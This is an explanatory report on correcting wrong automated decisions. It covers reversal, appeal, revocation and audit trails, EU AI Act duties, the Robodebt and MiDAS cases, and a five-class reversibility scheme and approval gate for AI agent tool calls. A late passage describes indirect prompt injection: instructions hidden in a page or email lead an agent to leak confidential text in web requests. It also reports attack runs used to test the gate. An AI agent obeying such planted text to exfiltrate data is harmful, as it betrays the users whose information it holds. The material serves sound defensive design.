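# Reversal, appeal, revocation and audit trails for decisions made by AI

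## What can be done after an automated decision goes wrong

Banks, insurers, shops and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) to deny claims, set prices, make payments and change records, and some of those decisions are wrong. Recourse means any way of correcting a wrong decision or making up for its effects. It takes four main forms: undoing what the system did (reversal), asking someone to look at the decision again (appeal), taking away the system's authority to act (revocation), and keeping a protected record of what happened (an audit trail). An audit trail doesn't correct anything by itself, but the other three are hard to do well without one.

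An invented example shows how they differ. A patient has paid a clinic €4,000 for a knee operation and expects her health insurer to reimburse her on Friday. On Tuesday night, the insurer's AI claims system matches her operation to the wrong exclusion in her policy. It denies the claim, closes the file and cancels Friday's payment. A denial letter goes out by post. On Saturday, her rent payment bounces because her account is €4,000 short, and her bank charges her a fee.

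### The decision and the actions

The denial is a decision, meaning a judgement about someone: this patient's policy does not cover this operation. Closing the file and cancelling the payment are actions, meaning changes in the world. (The insurer's own database counts as part of the world for this purpose, since other people and programs rely on it.)

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how far an AI system can change course, distinguishes the system's "epistemic state" (its context, beliefs and gathered information) from the "world state" (whatever it has changed outside itself). An operator can always roll back the epistemic state by truncating the context. Whether the operator can also roll back the world state depends on the actions that produced it.

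The insurer has to correct both the decision and the actions that followed from it, and it can easily fix one and miss the other. If a clerk overturns the denial but forgets the payment run, the patient has written confirmation of her cover but no money. If a clerk reinstates the payment and reopens the file but leaves the misread exclusion in place, the system may close the file again the next night. The distinction between decision and action is not perfectly clean, because recording "denied" in the file is already a small action that leads other programs to act on the entry.

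### What each form of recourse does for the patient

Reversal means undoing the effects of an action, by restoration or compensation. Restoration returns what the action changed to exactly its earlier state. Compensation is a second action, such as a refund, that offsets the first without erasing it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the party on whose authority the system acts must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. On Wednesday morning the closed file probably meets all three, because the insurer has Tuesday's backup, its own staff can load it, and nobody outside has relied on the change. If a doctor's report is added over the following week, loading the backup after that would delete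 the report. The same thing happened in the paper's file tests, where restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased legitimate edits made later. Actions vary considerably in how reversible they are, and closing a file is one of the easier ones to reverse.

Until Friday, the insurer can put the cancelled payment back in the queue without the patient ever noticing. After Friday, it can only compensate her by paying late. She would receive the €4,000, but the insurer would have to pay more to cover the bounced rent and the bank fee, and no payment would undo the damage to her landlord's opinion of her.

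If the system had made the opposite mistake and paid €4,000 to a stranger, the payment would have reached finality, the point after which the sender of a payment or a party to a trade can no longer cancel it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for AI systems that operate ordinary on-screen software, classes completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible. The insurer might still get its money back, but it would need the stranger's cooperation or a court.

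In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks someone who can change it to look at it again. It is the only one of the four that the patient can start herself. Its value depends on who reviews the decision. Meaningful human review requires a trained person who examines the evidence and has authority to change the outcome. Having a clerk reread and confirm the system's output is not enough. The patient also needs to know the reason for the decision. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people who get no insight into an algorithm's decision cannot challenge it when it is unfair or wrong. If the insurer's letter contains only the words "outside your policy", she has to guess which exclusion the system applied before she can show that it was the wrong one.

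Revocation withdraws the system's authority, so the claims database and the payment software reject its later actions. This protects the next patient who has the same operation, but it does not reopen this patient's file. It also delays all the claims that the system would have paid correctly, because they must now wait for staff.

The audit trail is a protected record from which others can reconstruct what the system did, on whose authority and under which rules. A good one lets the insurer establish that the system applied exclusion 14 instead of exclusion 41 at ten past eleven on Tuesday, and search for every other claim with the same mistake. If the record is poor, the person reviewing the appeal has little more than the outcome. Even a good record does not reverse the decision. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a log may preserve the earlier state even though the party concerned has no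 power to restore it and outsiders have already acted on the new one.

### Three parties with different problems

Like the patient, the principal and the deployer can have something to put right. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an AI system acts, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or carry out decisions. In the example, the insurer is both. If the insurer hires an outside firm to handle its claims, and that firm chooses and runs the AI system, the firm becomes the deployer. The insurer is still the principal, because the system spends the insurer's money and communicates with customers on its behalf. The patient has a contract with the insurer, but not with the claims firm or the company that built the system.

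The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a deployer in a similar way. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the European Commission's transparency guidelines, reports that deployer status depends on who is responsible for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, so an organisation can be a deployer without running the technology itself. A company that hires an advertising agency and leaves every choice about AI to the agency is not a deployer, but a brand that picks the tools or sets their parameters probably is. If the same reasoning applies to claims handling, whether an insurer is a deployer could depend on how closely it instructs its contractor.

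One control rarely meets the needs of the patient, the insurer and the claims firm. The patient wants her money, a correct record and an explanation. The insurer, as principal, wants to stop a system from making or refusing payments against its wishes, and to be able to show what it authorised. The claims firm wants accurate records and wants to find the other bad cases before a regulator or a journalist does.

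| Step | Patient | Insurer (principal) | Claims firm (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm restores its claims database | Hears nothing, and has no money if Friday has passed | Has correct files again, but still owes the payment | Has clean records |
| The insurer pays late and covers the bank fee | Has her money | Bears the cost, unless it recovers it from the firm | Still has a file marked "denied" |
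| The insurer revokes the system's access | Gains nothing | Faces no more wrong denials from this system | Has a backlog for its staff |
| The patient wins an appeal | Has a new decision and, if someone acts on it, her money | Settles one debt | Has one corrected case and perhaps the same fault |
| The firm keeps an audit trail | Benefits only if she or her reviewer can see it | Can check whether the firm kept to its instructions | Can defend itself and find similar cases |

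The database repair is the one to worry about because it looks like a complete success to the firm. The firm loads its backup, the totals agree, and someone closes the incident, but nobody writes to the patient, who still has a denial letter. If she takes the letter as final, she may not claim for the physiotherapy either, and the firm's databases will have no record of that.

### One error, many times over

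An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. A language model receives a task and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for looking up a policy, updating a claim or cancelling a payment. The model then requests one tool and fills in details such as a claim number and a new status. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. Waghmare and Sufi studied recorded agent runs from two test collections, in which the 1,209 harmless runs contained 8,761 tool calls, or about seven per run. A misreading at the second call can affect the five that follow. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. For example, the insurer's software may check that the agent is allowed to cancel payments, but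 this does not establish whether a cancelled payment can be made good.

A human assessor who misreads an exclusion can repeat the error only as fast as they read claims, and a colleague may well read it correctly. An automated system can apply the same misreading to every matching claim. Suppose the system handles 2,000 claims a night and the misread exclusion affects 1% of them. It then produces 20 wrong denials a night, or 600 in a 30-day month. If one patient in ten appeals, reviewers see 60 cases, probably spread across several reviewers and several weeks, so none of them may notice a pattern. The other 540 patients stay unpaid unless somebody looks for their cases in the audit trail. Revocation matters more for an automated system than for a human assessor because each night of delay adds another 20 wrong denials.

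### Recourse and prevention

Some tools try to stop wrong actions before they happen, while others undo them afterwards. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or a rule allows it. A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, and within what limits, so that a payment system can refuse anything beyond them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a way to check a proposed sequence of tool calls against the available information about the current state before any of them runs. It contrasts this approach with systems that clean up afterwards, such as SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions for the steps of a workflow when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure.

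Prevention reduces the number of people who need recourse, but it does nothing for those it misses, and it uses up staff attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed the recorded runs, all from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against their own approval gate. The gate would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attack runs where they could identify one, although 11 of those results depended on treating web retrieval as a possible data leak. It would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in the 1,209 harmless runs. At that rate, a claims department would average more than one interruption per claim, and staff would probably review the requests less carefully as the day went on.

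An approval gate might not have helped the patient. Suppose that on Tuesday night a staff member had seen the request to cancel the payment because the claim was denied. Cancelling the payment follows correctly from the denial, so the reviewer would have approved it. The mistake was in the reading of the policy, and a reviewer who checks only the action has no reason to open the policy.

### The high-risk category in EU law

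In the EU, much of what the law requires of a deployer depends on whether its system counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act. A system can qualify if it is a product covered by the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, or a safety component of such a product. It can also qualify if Annex III lists its use. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III covers recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, among other areas.

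The duties that depend on the category run from Article 8 to Article 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The most relevant for recourse are the deployer's own duties, which the European Commission's information site sets out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. A deployer must:

- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
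- suspend the system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk provisions to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals give late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. Legal 500 notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. Systems already on the market when their date arrives come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers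 of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The right to an explanation also depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article is outside the postponed sections, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear how far people can use this right before December 2027.

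The rules above may not apply to the patient in the example. The law firm William Fry reads the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI as excluding systems used solely for claims management from the insurance entry in Annex III. On that reading, the system that prices her health insurance is high-risk, but the system that refuses her claim is not. The guidelines could still change. Insurance law fills part of the gap. An opinion from EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, sets out what it expects of insurers that use AI under existing insurance rules, including on record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. A right to have a person review the refusal would have to come from other law, such as data protection law.

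## The case for requiring ways to correct automated decisions

Whether the insurer in the example should have to let the patient challenge its refusal depends on what recourse is for. People who favour such a duty make four arguments: correction reduces losses, it keeps options open while information is still arriving, people have a right to a hearing, and institutions that must answer for their errors have a reason to prevent them. Some of these arguments can hold where others fail, so the insurer may owe the patient a review even if it costs more than it saves.

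### Correction reduces loss

Suppose an automated system makes an error with probability p, and each error costs L. The expected loss per decision is pL. Now suppose that someone discovers a share d of the errors in time to act, and that correcting those errors restores a share r of the loss. Recourse then saves pL × dr, and the expected loss falls to

pL(1 − dr)

If p is 2% and L is $500, the expected loss is $10 per decision. With d = 0.3 and r = 0.9, it falls to $7.30. Judged by this reduction alone, recourse is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2.70 per decision.

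Most decisions need no correction, so the budget allows more for each correction than it might seem. In 1,000 decisions there are 20 errors, and someone discovers six of them, so the $2,700 comes to $450 for each error discovered. However, the same money also has to cover complaints about decisions that were right. If all six errors are discovered through complaints and only one complaint in three is justified, there are 18 complaints, and a reviewer can spend at most $150 on each, with nothing left for keeping records.

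Discovery limits the gain more than the quality of the undo does, as changing one number at a time makes clear:

| Share discovered (d) | Share restored (r) | Saving per decision | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | $2.70 | $7.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | $5.40 | $4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.90 | $9.10 |

Making the undo perfect adds only 30 cents to the saving, while doubling the rate of discovery doubles it. This result depends on the particular numbers, since the formula treats d and r alike. An office that caught 90% of its errors but could restore only 30% of the loss would gain more by improving the undo. But low discovery is the more likely problem when people don't know why a system refused them, or that a system was involved at all. The last row matches the earlier example, in which one in ten patients appealed.

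The formula treats d and r as independent, but an error found late is usually harder to undo. The average loss can also obscure severe harm, since an average of $500 could include a few people who lost their homes and many who lost only an afternoon.

The formula also counts losses no matter who bears them, which the insurer has no reason to do. If patients bear 90% of the loss, a review procedure that saves $2.70 per decision in total saves the insurer only 27 cents. The insurer would turn the procedure down if it cost $1 per decision, even though the total saving is larger than that. So the loss argument supports a requirement, not just advice to insurers about their own interests.

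### Keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on but never return to wilderness. If people will learn more about the wilderness's value over time, preserving it now is worth something extra, because they can still build later. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment can't be undone and there is a chance to learn more.

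The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that is 70% sure a claimant owes it $1,000. Suppose that collecting a real debt is worth $1,000 and collecting a false one does $1,500 of harm. Collecting today has an expected value of 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1,500 = $250, so it is better than never collecting. But if payslips will show in a month whether the debt is real, the office can wait and collect only if it is, which has an expected value of 0.7 × $1,000 = $700. The difference of $450 is the quasi-option value, and the office should wait unless a month's delay costs more than that.

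If the office can reverse the collection, it gets some of this flexibility without waiting. Suppose a later refund would repair two-thirds of the harm from a false debt. Collecting today then has an expected value of $700 − 0.3 × $500 = $550, so waiting is better only if the delay costs less than $150. An institution therefore has more reason to wait for the facts when it is worse at undoing its actions.

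Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the developer decided. A benefits office often can't assume this, because the claimant may look for her payslips only after she receives a letter. In that case, the office would learn nothing by waiting silently. It does better to send a provisional demand, which prompts her to answer but takes no money until she has had the chance to do so.

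### The right to a hearing

In American law, the government owes people due process when it takes certain things from them, which normally means notice and an opportunity to be heard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned when that opportunity must come. The question was whether the government had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it stopped someone's Social Security disability payments. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not, after weighing three factors:

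- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedures, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Under the procedures at issue in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a person who won a hearing after their benefits were cut off received full back payment. In the loss formula, r was high for the money, but the back payment came too late to buy food during the months without benefits.

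The second factor is close to the loss formula. People who see a hearing as a matter of respect may think the whole test relies too much on calculation, because a claimant who does owe the debt still has reason to want an explanation and a chance to answer, even though there is no error for a hearing to correct.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines both hearings and the balancing test for due process. A hearing does little for people who have not received meaningful notice of the reasons for a decision, or whose hearing officer presumes that the computer is right. The test is poorly suited to comparing the high fixed cost of working out a system's logic with the benefit of correcting many decisions. Suppose an expert would charge $100,000 to find out why a program misreads payslips, and one claimant lost $500. The investigation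 is not worth paying for in her case alone, but if the fault cost 5,000 people the same amount, their total loss is $2.5 million. Citron also observed that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public and the courts cannot review these changes. A claimant can therefore win her hearing while the altered rule stays in use.

### Having to answer for errors

An institution that pays for its errors has a reason to make fewer of them. Without recourse, an insurer that wrongly denies a claim loses nothing and keeps the money it owed. Suppose each wrong denial causes a $500 loss, and recourse catches 30% of these errors and makes the insurer repay 90% of the loss. Each error then costs the insurer $135 on average, so cutting its error rate from 2% to 1% saves $1.35 per decision, which it can spend on testing.

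A right that cannot be enforced does not create this incentive. Justice Megan Cavanagh of the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a right must be enforceable or it is "a mere hope" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2022).

The insurer can also reduce its bill by making errors harder to discover, for instance by sending vague letters or making its phone number hard to find, and this may well be cheaper than better testing. The incentive works as intended only if someone other than the insurer sets the rules for notice and access to records.

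### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced it from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

The commission's overview, available in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the process. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. In earlier years, a difference only triggered a manual review, in which an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 possible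 overpayments from three financial years, mostly online. If a person didn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It raised a debt wherever the resulting fortnightly income was too high for the benefit paid.

In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns her an income of A$500 in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She can appear to have been overpaid even though she declared everything correctly. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so the method was wrong in principle as well as inaccurate. By late January 2017, the department had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

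Robodebt was a rule-based system that did not learn from data. Its coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them, and the commission called it "extremely rigid" in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* records that the commission also found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm.

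People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many succeeded. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled against the method five times in 2017. The department corrected the individual cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal Carney's rulings or similar later ones. First-tier rulings were private, and an appeal to the second tier would have made them public.

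The commission judged that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, yet nobody with the power to revoke the scheme did so. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the later programmes, so about four-fifths came after the problems were apparent. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised or acted on it. In 2019, a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the Department of Human Services recalculated it to zero in the hope of ending the case. A second challenge, by a woman named Amato, ended in a settlement with a court declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

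The government did not reverse decisions on a large scale until 2020. According to the Tasmanian Times reprint, it repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Robodebt casts some doubt on the idea that liability makes institutions careful. The government expected its 2015 package, of which Robodebt was the main part, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) now puts the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. But taxpayers pay these costs, up to eleven years later, so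 the costs are a weak deterrent for the officials who wrote the proposal.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS was rule-based. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that staff had programmed MiDAS to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact. Such a conflict can come from a typing mistake, whereas fraud requires intent.

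The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) examined the program. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported from the audit that the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. Two months later, FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) covered a second audit, in which auditors called on the agency to explain its fraud accusations better. The agency did not promise until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the program's findings.

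MiDAS therefore lacked a usable appeal, although the law provided for hearings. People could not easily answer an accusation they did not understand, and a queue of 26,000 cases delayed the effect of any answer. The Federalist Society's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* describes the case of that name, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022. Benefit recipients claimed that the agency had violated their right to due process by intercepting their tax refunds, garnishing their wages and forcing them to repay benefits. The court decided whether they could seek damages, not whether their allegations were true, and the state settled the case later that year.

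The court answered yes, by four votes to three, where state law provides no other remedy. About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). But a 2019 ruling had limited the possible class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). This excluded anyone whose wages the state began taking in 2014, even if the accusation was false.

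### The burden on the person harmed

Critics object that recourse makes the victim of an error do the work of correcting it. Robodebt provides much evidence for this. The department asked for earnings details from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Only about 40% of people in the pilots had made contact, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. In Michigan, someone who represented claimants complained to FOX 17 that people took time off work for fraud hearings, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived.

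An institution can start a correction itself. When the Australian government refunded debts calculated by income averaging in 2020, it covered the whole group, not just those who had gone to the tribunal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency should not start or continue recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. Under that rule, the claimant keeps her money during the review, and a slow review delays the agency's recovery.

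I think of the objection as fatal only to schemes in which a complaint is the sole route to correction.

 Even then, an institution can search only for faults it already knows about, so somebody still has to be the first to complain.

### Respectability for a system that should not be used

Recourse can also make a bad system look acceptable. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that Robodebt had many technical problems but raised accurate debts based on the available information. The department's employees had contributed a good deal to that report. According to the commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, ministers and officials then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful when journalists, academics and a Senate committee criticised it. Individual appeals also helped the department, because it could fix each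 debt that the tribunal rejected without changing its method.

Taking away appeals would not have helped, because a tribunal ruling and an article by Carney led to the legal advice of 2018, and the averaging ended only after two people challenged it in court. But a successful appeal changed little beyond the one case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials identify tribunal rulings with wider significance and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and proposed a body to audit automated decisions.

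The objection is right that recourse can't justify a system that is unlawful or usually wrong. With d = 0.3 and r = 0.9, 73% of the loss remains whatever the error rate. If a system is wrong half the time at $500 an error, recourse reduces the expected loss from $250 to $182.50 per decision, so it makes more sense to switch the system off. Carney reaches a similar view of the Australian reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He argues that they protect individual rights better and have some promise, still untested, for reducing systemic harm, but do little about its more powerful structural causes.

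The Australian government accepted the recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle, and committed to a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. In March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for that framework to be legislated, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

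## Which actions can be undone

If an institution knows in advance which actions it can undo, it can let an AI system take those without asking and require a person's approval for the others. The three conditions for exact restoration are one way to tell them apart. Suppose the insurer's claims agent edits a draft letter, emails it to the patient and deletes a claim record it mistook for a duplicate.

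| Condition | Editing the draft | Emailing the letter | Deleting the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full record of the earlier state exists | Yes, if the software saved a copy first | Not in any useful sense, because what changed is that the patient has now read the letter | Only if the backup includes the latest entries |
| The insurer can write that state back without help | Yes | No, because the email is in someone else's mailbox | Yes, unless only an outside hosting company can load backups |
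| No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change | Yes, while the draft stays inside the company | No | Yes, unless the patient has looked for her claim online |

The draft is easy to restore, but the email can't be undone. Deleting the record may or may not be reversible. If the insurer needs the hosting company to load the backup, the deletion fails the second condition even though the data is safe. If the patient has logged in, found no claim and filed a new one, restoring the old record leaves her with two claims.

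Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on details that few people would think to check. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. When the page had not saved the draft, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting did not come back in any of the three. They tried only two drafts in each set-up, and the browsers ran under different conditions, so the results can't be used to rank browsers.

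### Newer work by other people

The third condition covers only outsiders, so an action can meet all three and still be unsafe to reverse. Putting an old copy back also removes whatever colleagues have added since, such as the doctor's report in the earlier example. This is the later-writer problem. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four versions of a text file, and all four gave the same results:

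| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Restores the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Leaves the file alone |

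A three-way merge compares the copy saved before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current file, and undoes only the agent's changes. If a colleague has since changed the same line, the merge can't safely separate the two changes, so it stops and leaves the file alone. This protects the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake stays until a person fixes it.

Software developers use Git to store a project as a series of saved versions called commits. The usual way to undo a commit is to go back by one, which worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had added a commit afterwards, going back by one removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this. The undo also partly failed when the project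 was in the middle of merging two lines of work. The files came back, but Git lost the markers showing that a merge was under way.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also deleted the colleague's row. The database now looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have shown a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test has to check both whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work has survived.

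Databases allow a safer kind of undo. If the agent has changed a claim from €4,000 to €400, the insurer can tell the database to set it back to €4,000 only if it is still €400. In the SQLite tests, this undo restored the agent's row when a colleague had changed a different row, but left the newer value in place when the colleague had changed the same one. The database's ordinary rollback command could not undo the agent's change because the tool had already made it permanent before returning. In all these tests, each change finished before the next began, so they don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file between the check and the restoration.

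### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. A call with several effects takes the class of the one that is hardest to recover from. The examples below come from their registry, which lists tools with a class and a reason for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Reading rows from a database |
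| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Ask every time | Closing a browser |
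| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough, as with disclosure or destruction of the only copy | Never act alone | Running a command that changes a database |

The difference between a restorable action and a compensable one can be very small. Deleting a newly created SQLite table usually returns the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table, which remains, empty, after the deletion. Most owners would accept that, so creating the table is compensable, though not strictly restorable.

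Under "never act alone", R4 actions are still allowed if a person authorises them. The classes are also valid only if the call succeeds as requested, so they give no protection if a tool malfunctions and deletes the wrong folder. Some labels in the registry are doubtful. Git commits, for example, are still listed as R1, although in the experiment with the unfinished merge, the documented undo did not restore everything.

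### How a call gets its class

A tool that runs database commands can look up one claim or delete them all, depending on the command the agent fills in. The registry therefore first classes each tool by the broadest effect it can have. Rules then lower the class for narrowly described requests, and the first rule that fits applies. If a detail is missing or no rule fits, the class stays high.

These rules have to describe what is safe, because a list of dangerous words would miss too much. In many databases, a command that reads data begins with the word SELECT, but a SELECT command can also call a function that changes data, so treating every SELECT command as R0 would be a mistake. A later review of the registry included a similar mistake, a suggestion to put a tool for searching a web page in R0 even though the tool has an option that writes the results to a file. In 738 checks, the software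 always assigned the class that its rules called for. Waghmare and Sufi took the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks are evidence that the software follows the rules but don't show whether the rules are right.

The software treats a tool with no registry entry and no trusted label of its own as R4. Wrongly guessing R4 wastes a few seconds of a person's time on an unnecessary question, while wrongly guessing R0 could lose the insurer a record that nobody can replace. But guessing R4 also adds approval requests, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who see too many of them start to click "approve" by reflex. An agent with many unfamiliar tools would produce too many requests.

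An organisation can lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. Waghmare and Sufi allow a snapshot to turn a call into R1 only if the software confirms the copy before the call runs. Otherwise, the call keeps its original class. A saved file also does not make a payment or a change of access rights in the same task any safer. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, snapshots removed only one request for staff to approve a harmless call, because few of the calls were file edits that qualified.

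The class then goes to the approval gate. In the tested version, the gate sends every R2, R3 and R4 call to a person for approval. It makes no decision on R0 and R1 calls, so any other permission rules in the agent's software still apply. An organisation can change these settings, for example to refuse R4 calls outright.

### Why disclosure is irreversible

Deleting a message after someone has read it does not undo the disclosure, and the reader may already have copied it or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, and an organisation cannot lower the class while the action remains a disclosure. *Parallax* likewise excludes disclosures from what its snapshots can undo, and it calls for human approval before irreversible external actions. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, has a separate label, "agent-reversible",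 for cases where the software can restore the agent's own state but people outside the system may already have seen the effect.

*Revisable by Design* treats a sent email differently. It classifies actions as idempotent (they do not change the world), reversible, compensable or irreversible. A sent email is compensable because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting. If it told a patient's employer about her diagnosis, a correction would not undo the disclosure and might draw attention to it. When the class depends only on the tool, both emails get the same one, so it is safer to treat both as irreversible, though this means more questions about harmless messages.

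Side effects can make a call hard to classify. If the agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies an outside contractor, Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by the edit alone. They acknowledge that someone who counted every possible notification would choose a higher class.

An agent can disclose confidential text through an action that looks like reading. To fetch a web page, it sends a request to the site's server, and it can put confidential text in the address it requests. The site's owner can then find the text in the server's logs. An attacker can trigger this by hiding instructions in a page or an email that the agent reads. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, explains the danger through what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted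 content and a way to send data out. A tool for searching email provides only part of this combination, so the danger depends on what other tools the agent has.

For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard that tracks what the agent has already done. After the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

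### How well the classes and the gate worked

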